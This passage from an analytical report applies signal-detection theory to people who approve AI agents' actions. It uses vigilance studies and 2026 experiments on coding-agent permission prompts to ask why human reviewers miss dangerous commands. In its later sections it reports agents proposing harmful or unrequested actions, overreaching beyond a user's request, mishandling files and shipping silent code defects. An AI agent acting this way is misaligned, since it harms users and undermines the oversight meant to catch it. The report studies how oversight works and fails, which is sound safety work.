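Among screeners on long sessions, detection held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time when bags came quickly. Buser and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners in that study handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. So the airport evidence supports this view only when the workload is low or average. Only 15% of the images in Buser and colleagues' study came at a high workload, so preventing busy spells would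 have raised the overall detection rate only slightly. Buser and colleagues suggest that most screeners could manage sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, based on how long the screeners worked on average and how long they said they would like to work.

Breaks may still be worth having to reduce distress. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) found that people performed equally well with and without breaks in a simulated hour of screening. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found, in a similar test, more distress among those who worked without breaks.

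### The contrary result from Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied the same job in Norway and found that detection did fall. Their data cover 610,104 women and nearly 3 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the tenth and the hundredth case in a batch, true positives fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, or by 5%. False positives fell from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings, or by about 15%. (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, summarising the Norwegian study, put that second fall at 19%.)

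The Norwegian figures have their own weaknesses. Staff sometimes moved suspicious cases to the front of the queue, which left fewer cancers later in the batch. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases for this reason, but they had no batches in reverse order to check the rest against. They also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so the figures leave out cancers that both missed.

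Still, the results look very much like a change in criterion. The detection rate fell from 88.6% to 86.9% and the false-alarm rate from 5.2% to 4.5%. Those rates imply that d′ stayed at about 2.8 while c rose from 0.21 to 0.29.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened in England, where they found a rising criterion and no matching change in d′. They extend the multiple-decision model from rare targets to time on task, proposing that as a session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and need more evidence to recall anyone. They attribute the smaller loss of detections in England to where readers there started on the curve that relates detections to false alarms. When readers are recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer, becoming slightly stricter mostly drops healthy women, but the same shift leads to more missed cancers when readers are already more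 selective.

We can check this explanation roughly, because the slope of that curve is exp(c × d′), the ratio of heights used earlier to find the cheapest cut-off. For the Norwegian radiologists overall, the slope was about 2.2, so lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowered the detection rate by about 2.2 points. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) gives figures for 33 of the English centres, and they put the first reader's slope at about 1.9. The English readers were therefore on a slightly flatter part of the curve, as they would have to be if the explanation were right, but at that slope they would still miss more cancers by reducing false alarms. This calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the true curve may be flatter.

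The two studies may not disagree. In the English data, each additional five cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 cases, that is a fall of about 4% in the odds, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. The Norwegian fall of 5% is well inside that range. Over 200 cases, the English estimate becomes a fall of about 8%, and the interval includes both no change and a fall of 20%.

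In both countries, though, the fall in false alarms counts against the simplest form of the first view, in which only d′ changes.

### What a constant detection rate is worth

If the neutral reviewer in the running example changed as the English readers appeared to, with false alarms falling by 30% and detection staying the same, the cost of an action would drop from $4.46 to $4.22. If the reviewer also sped up by a quarter, the cost would drop to $4.10.

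Forced breaks would then add to the cost. Under a rule like the European one, with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, a reviewer can check only 40 actions between breaks, so the breaks add $0.25 in wages to each action. Each break would also return the reviewer to the start of a session, when false alarms are most common.

These savings disappear if detection slips even a little. One percentage point of detection is worth $0.20 per action in the example, while one point of false alarms is worth about $0.05. The 30% fall in false alarms saves $0.24, so a drop in detection of just 1.2 points would cancel it. The next table compares the possibilities:

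| After 200 actions | H | F | d′ | c | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84% | 16% | 2.00 | 0 | $4.46 |
| False alarms fall 30%, detection holds | 84% | 11% | 2.22 | 0.11 | $4.22 |
| Criterion rises as much as in Norway | 80% | 12% | 2.00 | 0.16 | $5.12 |
| False alarms fall 30%, d′ holds | 78% | 11% | 2.00 | 0.22 | $5.41 |

The second and fourth rows have the same false-alarm rate but differ by $1.19 per action. A break wastes money in the second row, but in the fourth, a break that returned the criterion to zero would save $0.95 on the next action. The fourth row's drop in detection, from 84% to 78%, is close to the English data's best estimate of an 8% relative fall. Even with a million women, the data show that recalls fall but don't establish that detection holds as steadily as the second row requires.

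Hospitals may reasonably weigh these results differently. The fall in false alarms could outweigh a small loss of detection if a miss cost less or a false alarm cost more, but it doesn't when a miss costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $5.

### Conditions that an approval queue may lack

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to other tasks. They expect the results to apply best to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology. Several features of breast screening may have sustained the readers' performance, and an approval queue may have none of these features.

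One difference is control over pace. Breast screening readers take as long as they need over each case and choose when to rest. An approval reviewer has an agent waiting for an answer and more actions queuing behind it. The airport screeners whose detection fell were under that kind of pressure.

Training is another difference. English readers must qualify formally, read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test on a standard set of mammograms. A reviewer who handles 960 actions a day would pass 5,000 in little more than five days, but would learn little from that practice if nobody told them which actions were harmful. Experience seems to matter even among specialists. The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a US study in which the odds of recall rose with every hour of the day. The English pattern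 was the opposite, but the US study measured the time of day, not the time since a break.

In England, every woman's mammograms also get a second reading. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that the second reader alone caught 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected, or 8.9%. When the two disagreed, a third reader or a panel decided. As a result, the programme recalled 4.08% of women, whereas the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76%. If a second reviewer raised detection in the same proportion in the running example, misses would cost $1.64 less per action. That saving would exceed the $0.50 cost of the extra review time, though settling disagreements would use up some of the difference.

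The second reviewer would have to work independently, which is hard to arrange. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found that only 34% of the women in the English data had a second reader who couldn't see the first reader's decision. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. People may also put in less effort when someone else has already checked. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* had two people inspect images in turn, and the first spent 8.9 seconds on each image while the second spent 7.0.

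Finally, English readers eventually learn about both kinds of mistake. They take part in the clinics that examine recalled women, and each centre holds a monthly review of cancers that appeared between screenings. The airport screeners got immediate feedback on test images. An approval reviewer who hears mainly about false alarms may reject less and decide faster. Rejections and review times in the approval log would then fall as they did in the English data, even if the reviewer was missing more harmful actions.

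## Whether discrimination, reluctance or inattention is what changes

Suppose the neutral reviewer in the running example catches 84% of harmful actions early in a shift but only 77% by the end. A fall in d′ or a rise in c could each produce that drop. So could inattention, if the reviewer starts approving some actions without examining them. Psychologists call such decisions lapses. Misses cost $4.53 per action in every case, but the cost of false alarms depends on the cause:

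| What changed | F | Misses | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ fell from 2 to 1.5 | 22.7% | $4.53 | $1.12 | $6.15 |
| c rose from 0 to 0.25 | 10.6% | $4.53 | $0.52 | $5.56 |
| Reviewer approved 8% of actions unexamined | 14.6% | $4.53 | $0.72 | $5.75 |

(The totals include $0.50 for time and may differ by a cent from the sum of the rounded parts.)

The totals differ by at most $0.60, so the cause matters more for the remedy than for the price. Lost discrimination may call for rest, and reluctance may call for a reminder of what a miss costs. But a reviewer who has stopped reading needs an interruption, like the telephone call that helped Mackworth's observers, or a gate that blocks approval for the first few seconds.

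At the losses in this example, a reminder would save money in all three cases, because even a neutral reviewer rejects too rarely to minimize cost. If the reminder lowered c by 0.25, it would save $1.10 per action when c had risen, $0.95 when d′ had fallen and $0.67 when the reviewer was lapsing. But restoring d′ in the second case would save $1.70, and ending the lapses in the third would save $1.30. A manager who misjudges the cause may therefore see some improvement and stop looking for the better remedy.

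### How one cause passes for another

False alarms normally rise when d′ falls and drop when c rises. *Beyond detection rate* explains that this difference disappears when false alarms are already close to zero, because they can hardly fall further.

A reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a c of 0.8 might see 50 sound actions in each half of a test, with c rising to 1.3 between the halves. The true false-alarm rate falls from 1.1% to 0.3%, but the most likely number of false alarms is zero in both halves. After the usual correction of half a trial, both halves get the same false-alarm rate, and the calculated d′ falls from about 3.0 to 2.5, even though the true d′ is still 3.

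In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many reported losses of sensitivity arise this way. They supported the argument with an experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted every word, d′ seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared the targets with only the lures, which drew more false alarms, the criterion still rose but d′ did not fall.

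Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, object that the lures changed the decision. Ordinary words, lures and targets each have their own bell curve. People could therefore have used two cut-offs instead of one, and there are three distances between curves to measure. The researchers also point out that the task lasted only 12 minutes and that people did it online, wherever they liked, possibly with others present.

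Fraulini and colleagues add that a false-alarm rate near zero distorts estimates of the criterion as well as d′. That is true of the reviewer above, whose c would appear to rise by 0.25 when it had really risen by 0.5. But the apparent fall in d′ is still spurious. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they think this doesn't justify concluding that real losses never happen.

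This problem should be smaller at an approval gate than in a short laboratory test. The reviewer in the running example sees about 950 sound actions a day, so wrongly rejecting even 1% of them produces nine or ten false alarms. However, many of those actions may be so routine that nobody would reject them at any plausible cut-off, like the everyday objects in the word task. Sound actions that look alarming are the equivalent of lures. To find out whether c has moved, a manager should look at false alarms on these actions separately, but still use the overall false-alarm rate to calculate the price.

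The same problem makes it hard to tell what a remedy has changed. In one experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an abbreviated, 18-minute vigilance task, some with regular feedback on their performance. Those with feedback became less reluctant to respond than the others did. Their d′ also fell less, by 0.40 on a standardised scale compared with 1.09 without feedback. Feedback may have protected both d′ and the criterion. But Thomson and colleagues criticised this sort of task, and some of the apparent benefit to d′ may really be a benefit to the criterion.

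### An index that falls by itself

Some researchers avoid d′ and use an index called A′ instead, hoping to do without the assumption of bell curves. It estimates the area under the curve from a single pair of rates:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

This formula also has hidden assumptions. Klein and Feltmate report simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true sensitivity was constant. In the running example, A′ is 0.906 for the neutral reviewer and 0.861 for the reluctant one with c = 1, though both have a d′ of 2. A neutral reviewer would score 0.861 only if d′ fell to about 1.56. A manager who relied on A′ might therefore mistake reluctance for lost sensitivity and schedule rest for a reviewer who needed a reminder.

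Klein and Feltmate had themselves reported a fall in A′ from about 0.905 to 0.886 in an earlier experiment, a result they now treat with caution. In the simulations, d′-style measures with the half-trial correction performed much better. So did hierarchical Bayesian fits, which estimate everyone's figures together and pull extreme ones toward the group average, so that one person's lack of false alarms affects the result less. The number of trials still matters, because neither method can recover a change that did not show up in responses to a handful of sound actions.

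### Telling lapses from poor judgement

Lapses can look like a loss of discrimination and a rise in reluctance at the same time. Suppose the reviewer in the opening table approves 8% of actions unexamined but still has a d′ of 2 and a c of zero on the rest. The detection rate is then 77.3% and the false-alarm rate is 14.6%, from which the standard formulas give a d′ of 1.80 and a c of 0.15.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain that a yes-or-no test yields only two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Those can't determine four unknowns (sensitivity, the criterion, the rate of lapses and what people answer when they lapse), so more data of the same kind won't separate them.

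Asking people how sure they are after each decision provides more data, because the analyst can treat each boundary between confidence levels as a separate cut-off. Six levels, from certain approval to certain rejection, give five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same set of actions, and plotting these pairs gives a curve. In 1970 John Swets and Alfred Kristofferson recommended collecting such curves, using signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, and aiming for false-alarm rates above 2%. The neutral reviewer in the running example meets both conditions, while the reluctant one, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, barely meets the second.

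To isolate lapses, researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people respond at each strength. The result is an S-shaped psychometric curve. Gyles and colleagues use a version that we can write as:

share rejected = (1 − ℓ) × Φ[(x − κ) / τ] + ℓ × g

Here x is the strength of the evidence, κ is the cut-off, τ is the noise in the person's judgement, ℓ is the share of decisions that are lapses, and g is the share of lapses in which the person guesses "yes". A stricter cut-off shifts the curve to the right, and noisier judgement makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive person can miss even the most obvious signals.

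McCarley and Yamani (2021) introduced this method to vigilance research in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They compared the performance of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people. According to Klein and Feltmate, an earlier analysis of a large study using the same task had found a highly significant fall in A′. With the new method, there was evidence of lapses instead. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a test on 356 people that used a noisy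 display and 40 decisions a minute to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The criterion rose and lapses increased, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a badly specified model.

Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the loss that McCarley and Yamani found. People in that task had to compare each display with a remembered standard, and the memory may have become less precise over time. If the same happens to approval reviewers, showing the user's request and the relevant rules beside each action might preserve d′ better than a break would.

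In their 2026 experiment, Skinner and colleagues tried to separate lapses from decisions by having people label every image "short" or "long", so that a missing answer no longer looked like a decision that no target was present. Missing answers became more common, but they didn't account for the rise in the criterion. In the laboratory's earlier experiment, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, d′ had fallen as the criterion rose. This time d′ did not change, which may be partly because the images stayed on screen about twice as long. An approval gate also requires an answer for every action, but a reviewer can click "approve" without reading, so lapses would still be hidden among the approvals.

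Gyles and colleagues' experiment used the task closest to an approval reviewer's. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers showing activity on four servers, and they pressed a key if the activity looked malicious. Malicious activity averaged 510 and normal activity 490, with a standard deviation of 20, so participants could reach a d′ of at most 1 if they used one number, or 2 if they averaged all four perfectly.

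Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate among the 180 people in the analysis rose from 5% to 7%, and when they lapsed, they became less likely to guess that the activity was malicious. But their judgement also became slightly less noisy, which by our calculation raised d′ on attentive trials from about 1.5 to 1.6. These changes partly offset each other, so the detection rate fell by only about one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the running example, a drop of that size would cost $0.20 per action.

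The criterion didn't move, which is unusual. Gyles and colleagues think this may be because the instructions said that normal values were generally below 500 and malicious ones above it, so people could remember a numerical cut-off. A written rule for rejection might also keep an approval reviewer's criterion steady, at least for actions that involve a countable quantity, such as the number of records a command would delete. But the experiment lasted only 12 minutes and 20% of the trials were malicious, so it doesn't show how a reviewer would behave after hours of almost entirely sound actions.

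### When harmful actions differ more than sound ones

So far, we have assumed that the curves for harmful and sound actions have the same width. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested that assumption with 31 professional airport screeners and 128 images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. In some blocks, the screeners decided as they would at work, while in others they were told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless.

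Ten screeners barely changed how often they rejected bags, so the researchers left them out. Among the rest, the stricter instruction raised false alarms from 9% to 25%. Detection rose from 79% to 90% for items the screeners knew from training and from 58% to 71% for new ones. But the calculated d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for known items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for new ones. The screeners probably hadn't become worse at the task, since they took longer over each image and looked directly at the prohibited items about as often as before.

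A better explanation is that the curve for bags with prohibited items is wider than the curve for harmless bags, because some weapons are obvious and others are hard to recognise. Sterchi and colleagues use a measure that allows for this:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for bags with prohibited items. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. With s at 0.6, d_a hardly changed between the two instructions. It went from 2.03 to 2.08 for known items and from 1.28 to 1.19 for new ones. In a second experiment, the researchers estimated s directly from 122 screeners' confidence ratings, and the average was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60). In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein recommend d_a for memory research, based on simulations.

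Harmful agent actions probably vary in the same way, since a command that wipes a database is easier to recognise than one that quietly copies a password. If so, d′ will rise as a reviewer becomes more reluctant to reject, which could hide a loss of discrimination. The Norwegian radiologists described earlier had an almost constant d′ while their criterion rose. If s were 0.6, their d_a would have fallen only from 2.64 to 2.59, so a change in criterion is still the main explanation.

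Unequal widths have a larger effect on price forecasts. Suppose we have measured the neutral reviewer's rates as 84% and 16%, and want to know what an action would cost if the cut-off moved:

| False-alarm rate after the move | Cost if widths are equal | Cost if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | $3.28 | $3.95 |
| 16% (no move) | $4.46 | $4.46 |
| 2% | $10.61 | $7.50 |

With unequal widths, persuading the reviewer to reject more readily saves $0.51 per action instead of $1.18, and a drift toward approval costs less. The current price is the same in both columns because it depends only on the measured rates. A team should therefore calculate it directly from H and F, and use d′ or d_a only to predict the effect of a change. Sterchi and colleagues advise starting with the two rates, then calculating sensitivity with s at both 0.5 and 1 to see whether the conclusion holds. They warn against assuming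 s is near 0.5 when people discriminate poorly, because s probably moves closer to 1 as sensitivity falls.

### Measuring a working team

A review team can estimate its false-alarm rate from the approval log. When 1% of actions are harmful, rejections of harmful actions add at most one percentage point to the overall rejection rate, so treating every rejection as a false alarm overstates the cost of false alarms by no more than about $0.05 per action. The team can't tell from the log which approvals were mistakes, so it needs seeded harmful actions to estimate the detection rate.

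The precision of d′ and c depends on how many actions of each kind the reviewer has judged:

SE(d′) = √{H(1 − H) / [N_H × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_F × φ(z(F))²]}

SE(c) = SE(d′) / 2

SE is the standard error, N_H is the number of seeded items, N_F is the number of sound actions, and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. Ten shifts supply nearly 10,000 sound actions, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the seeded items. The next table assumes that the team catches 84% of them and wrongly rejects 16% of sound actions:

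| Seeded items | Standard error of d′ | 95% interval for H | 95% interval for cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 71–92% | $2.96–$6.99 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 76–90% | $3.31–$6.18 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 80–87% | $3.84–$5.27 |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | 82–86% | $4.15–$4.87 |

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty in H, with the losses and the base rate treated as known. Even so, the interval from 100 seeded items includes the cost at the start of the shift and all three costs in the opening table. With only that data, a team couldn't tell whether its reviewers' performance had declined, let alone why.

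Measuring a change during the shift takes far more items than measuring the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two periods at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeded items needed in each period is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [H₁(1 − H₁) + H₂(1 − H₂)] / (H₁ − H₂)²

Detecting a fall from 84% to 77% would take about 525 items from the first hour and another 525 from the last. Suppose that 12 of the 120 actions a reviewer sees each hour are seeded, with ten typical harmful actions and two blatant ones. Five reviewers would supply 400 typical items in a day, enough to estimate the average price to within about $0.70. Comparing the first hour with the last would take them 53 shifts in total, or about 11 working days. Reviewing the seeded actions would add about $0.06 to the cost of reviewing each real one.

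The log can begin to show the cause sooner. Between the first and last hours, false alarms should rise by 6.8 percentage points if d′ has fallen to 1.5, and fall by 5.3 points if c has risen to 0.25. After ten shifts, the standard error of that change is about 1.6 points, small enough to tell a drop in d′ from a rise in c. Lapses would lower false alarms by only 1.3 points, which would be hard to distinguish from no change. The comparison requires the actions to be similar at both times of day. If agents delete more in the evening, rejections may rise even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

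The blatant items are meant to detect lapses, because an attentive reviewer should catch practically all of them whatever the cut-off. A full psychometric curve would need a scale for how suspicious an action looks, which doesn't exist for agent actions. If the reviewer approves 8% of actions unexamined, the chance of catching 36 blatant items in a row is just under 5%. At two an hour, the team would need 18 shifts to collect 36 from the last hour of the day. A perfect score rules out complete inattention but not skimming, since a reviewer who glances at each action might still notice a blatant one.

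Seeding at this rate also raises the share of harmful actions in the queue from 1% to about 11%, which should make the reviewer less reluctant to reject. A price based on these measurements is therefore right for a team that keeps seeding at this rate, but probably too low for one that stops after the measurement. Seeding one item an hour would change the reviewer's behavior less, but comparing the first hour with the last would then take more than 500 shifts.

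The choice of items can introduce a larger error than sampling does at any of these sample sizes. The screeners in Sterchi and colleagues' experiment caught 79% of the prohibited items they knew from training and 58% of the new ones. At a cost of $0.20 for each point of detection, a team that seeded only familiar kinds of harm could underestimate its price by $4.20 per action if the real threats were new. Adding more familiar items would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

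## Whether these findings hold for people approving AI agents' actions

Most of the evidence so far comes from people listening for tones, reading scans or searching luggage. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of people approving the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. These reviewers caught a far smaller share of dangerous commands than radiologists catch of cancers or airport screeners catch of weapons, and the share fell as sessions went on. But the published figures leave out false alarms, so they don't show whether reviewers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or more reluctant to reject commands.

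### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it never ran anything dangerous.

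Only 143 testers rejected the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, well below the 20% floor that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

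Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The approval rate may have risen during the year, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put it at 93% in March.

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 1% of actions are harmful, as in the running example, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The figure for plans is also hard to interpret, because people often reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach.

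Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action graded 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so we can't convert them into a miss rate per action.

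### What the missing false-alarm rate hides

To calculate d′ for the testers, we need to know how often they rejected sound commands. One option is to borrow the 3% rejection rate from ordinary use. The table prices the testers' performance on that assumption, using the running example's 30 seconds per review, and adds a case in which false alarms fell during the session:

| | H | F | d′ | c | Cost per action | Saving over no review |
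|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 | $17.25 | $2.75 |
| After 50 prompts, F unchanged | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 | $19.65 | $0.35 |
| After 50 prompts, F falls | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 | $19.52 | $0.48 |

If false alarms stayed at 3%, the testers lost most of their ability to discriminate (d′). If false alarms fell to 0.5%, d′ did not change, and the whole decline came from a shift in their criterion. A false-alarm rate of about 0.9% would fit a third explanation, in which testers approved more and more prompts without reading them.

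The borrowed rate is also doubtful as a starting point. With March's rejection rate of 7%, d′ would be 0.52 early in the session and −0.17 later, which would mean that tired testers rejected dangerous commands less often than ordinary ones. But many rejections in ordinary use probably have nothing to do with danger. If testers wrongly rejected only one sound command in a thousand, their overall detection rate of 13.6% would imply a d′ of 2, the same as in the running example, and a c of 2.1. A reviewer with that d′ who matched rejections to a base rate of one in a thousand would miss 87% of harmful actions, close to the testers' 86%.

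So the study's results could reflect either poor discrimination or ordinary discrimination combined with extreme reluctance. The distinction hardly affects the price, because after 50 prompts review saves less than $0.50 per action either way, compared with $15.54 for the neutral reviewer. But the remedy still depends on which explanation is right.

Measuring the false-alarm rate would not have required a larger study. About 430 ordinary prompts from each part of the session would usually be enough to tell a rate of 3% from one of 0.5%, though it would take somewhat more if a few people produced most of the rejections. The testers must have answered many thousands of ordinary prompts between them.

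Even with that rate, the study could not show which of the first three views is right, because by the fiftieth prompt a tester has worked for longer, handled more prompts and seen a longer run of harmless ones. Separating these causes would require varying the pace and adding dangerous commands to some sessions from the start.

The decline is also less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts fastest would have reached 50 soonest, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

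The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything they cared about. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of research on overseeing AI, much of which uses artificial checking tasks. Defenders of the fourth view could fairly object that the study didn't test experienced people doing their own work. And Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells the automated alternative and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

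In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post replying to Anthropic, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that people who must keep clicking "OK" won't stay careful. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about attacks hidden in content an agent reads.

### Prompts that don't show the harm

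Such a low detection rate could have causes other than fatigue. Even an alert reviewer cannot tell harmful actions from sound ones if they look the same on the screen.

In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes a standard two-part command. The command works as intended in one workspace but causes damage in another. Someone who sees only the text has a d′ of zero, however rested they are. The paper tested automated reviewers on such pairs and found that those relying on text blocked both the dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, and only observing the effects reduced both.

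The same problem occurs in real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 of which involved the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

The format of approval prompts may also help explain why users reject so many more plans than commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format, while plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. However, a better display doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed a task's requirements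 and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

The same person may also review an agent's code and its actions differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but it is still a reason not to expect much from reminding reviewers of the consequences of a miss.

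*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver, so it does not show that users are content. An organisation that used past approvals to decide which actions to approve automatically could therefore make its reviewers' mistakes permanent.

### Smaller tests that report more

The closest independent check on Anthropic's result is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which measured both kinds of error. In the study, people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

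The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions. That gives a d′ of 1.8 and a c of 0.66. In the running example, their errors would cost $8.37 per action, about twice as much as the neutral reviewer's. Many of the misses came from one proposal, in which 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Without that proposal, detection rises to 68% and d′ to about 2.0.

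These reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers. The second view predicts this, because overreach made up 39% of the actions. But the reviewers also read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions, so we can't attribute the difference to the base rate.

Comparisons within Yan's study are more informative. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight required actions and sent the other ten to the person. That cut prompts by almost half and raised the share that were overreach to 70%. On the third view, fewer prompts should have helped, and on the second, more frequent overreach should have. Yet filtering the queue did not make people more careful. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. The session may have been too short for people to tire or to learn how common overreach was.

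A third group set standing rules for types of action, and mostly chose to be asked each time. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Their rules determined which prompts they saw, so comparing them with the other groups is less reliable, but choosing to be asked clearly did not make them strict.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that oversight can improve during a session. They gave 36 people six Python tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed visibly on another, and on the third contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. People resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they resolved 51.4% in the second.

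Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Still, the gain is the opposite of what Anthropic found, and Anthropic's testers had no reason to think they were missing anything. A visible failure also helped, but only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects on the very next task, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern resembles the short-lived benefit of showing baggage screeners a burst of common targets.

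### Estimating a reviewer's state from platform data

Seeded items measure detection directly, but they accumulate slowly. Several papers from 2026 propose checking data that the approval platform already collects for signs of trouble.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight needs. They suggest looking for shorter reviews while approvals stay constant, less frequent disagreement, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The load limits proposed in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would also use the time spent on each action and the share of decisions overridden.

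Each of these signs is ambiguous on its own. Fewer rejections could mean that the reviewer has a stricter criterion for rejecting or that the agent has improved. The size of the fall helps a little to distinguish the two. If harmful actions became ten times rarer in the running example, the neutral reviewer's rejection rate would fall only from 16.6% to 15.9%. A larger fall must come from the reviewer or from a change in how alarming the sound actions look. A loss of d′ raises the rejection rate, so a manager who watched only for falling rejections would miss it.

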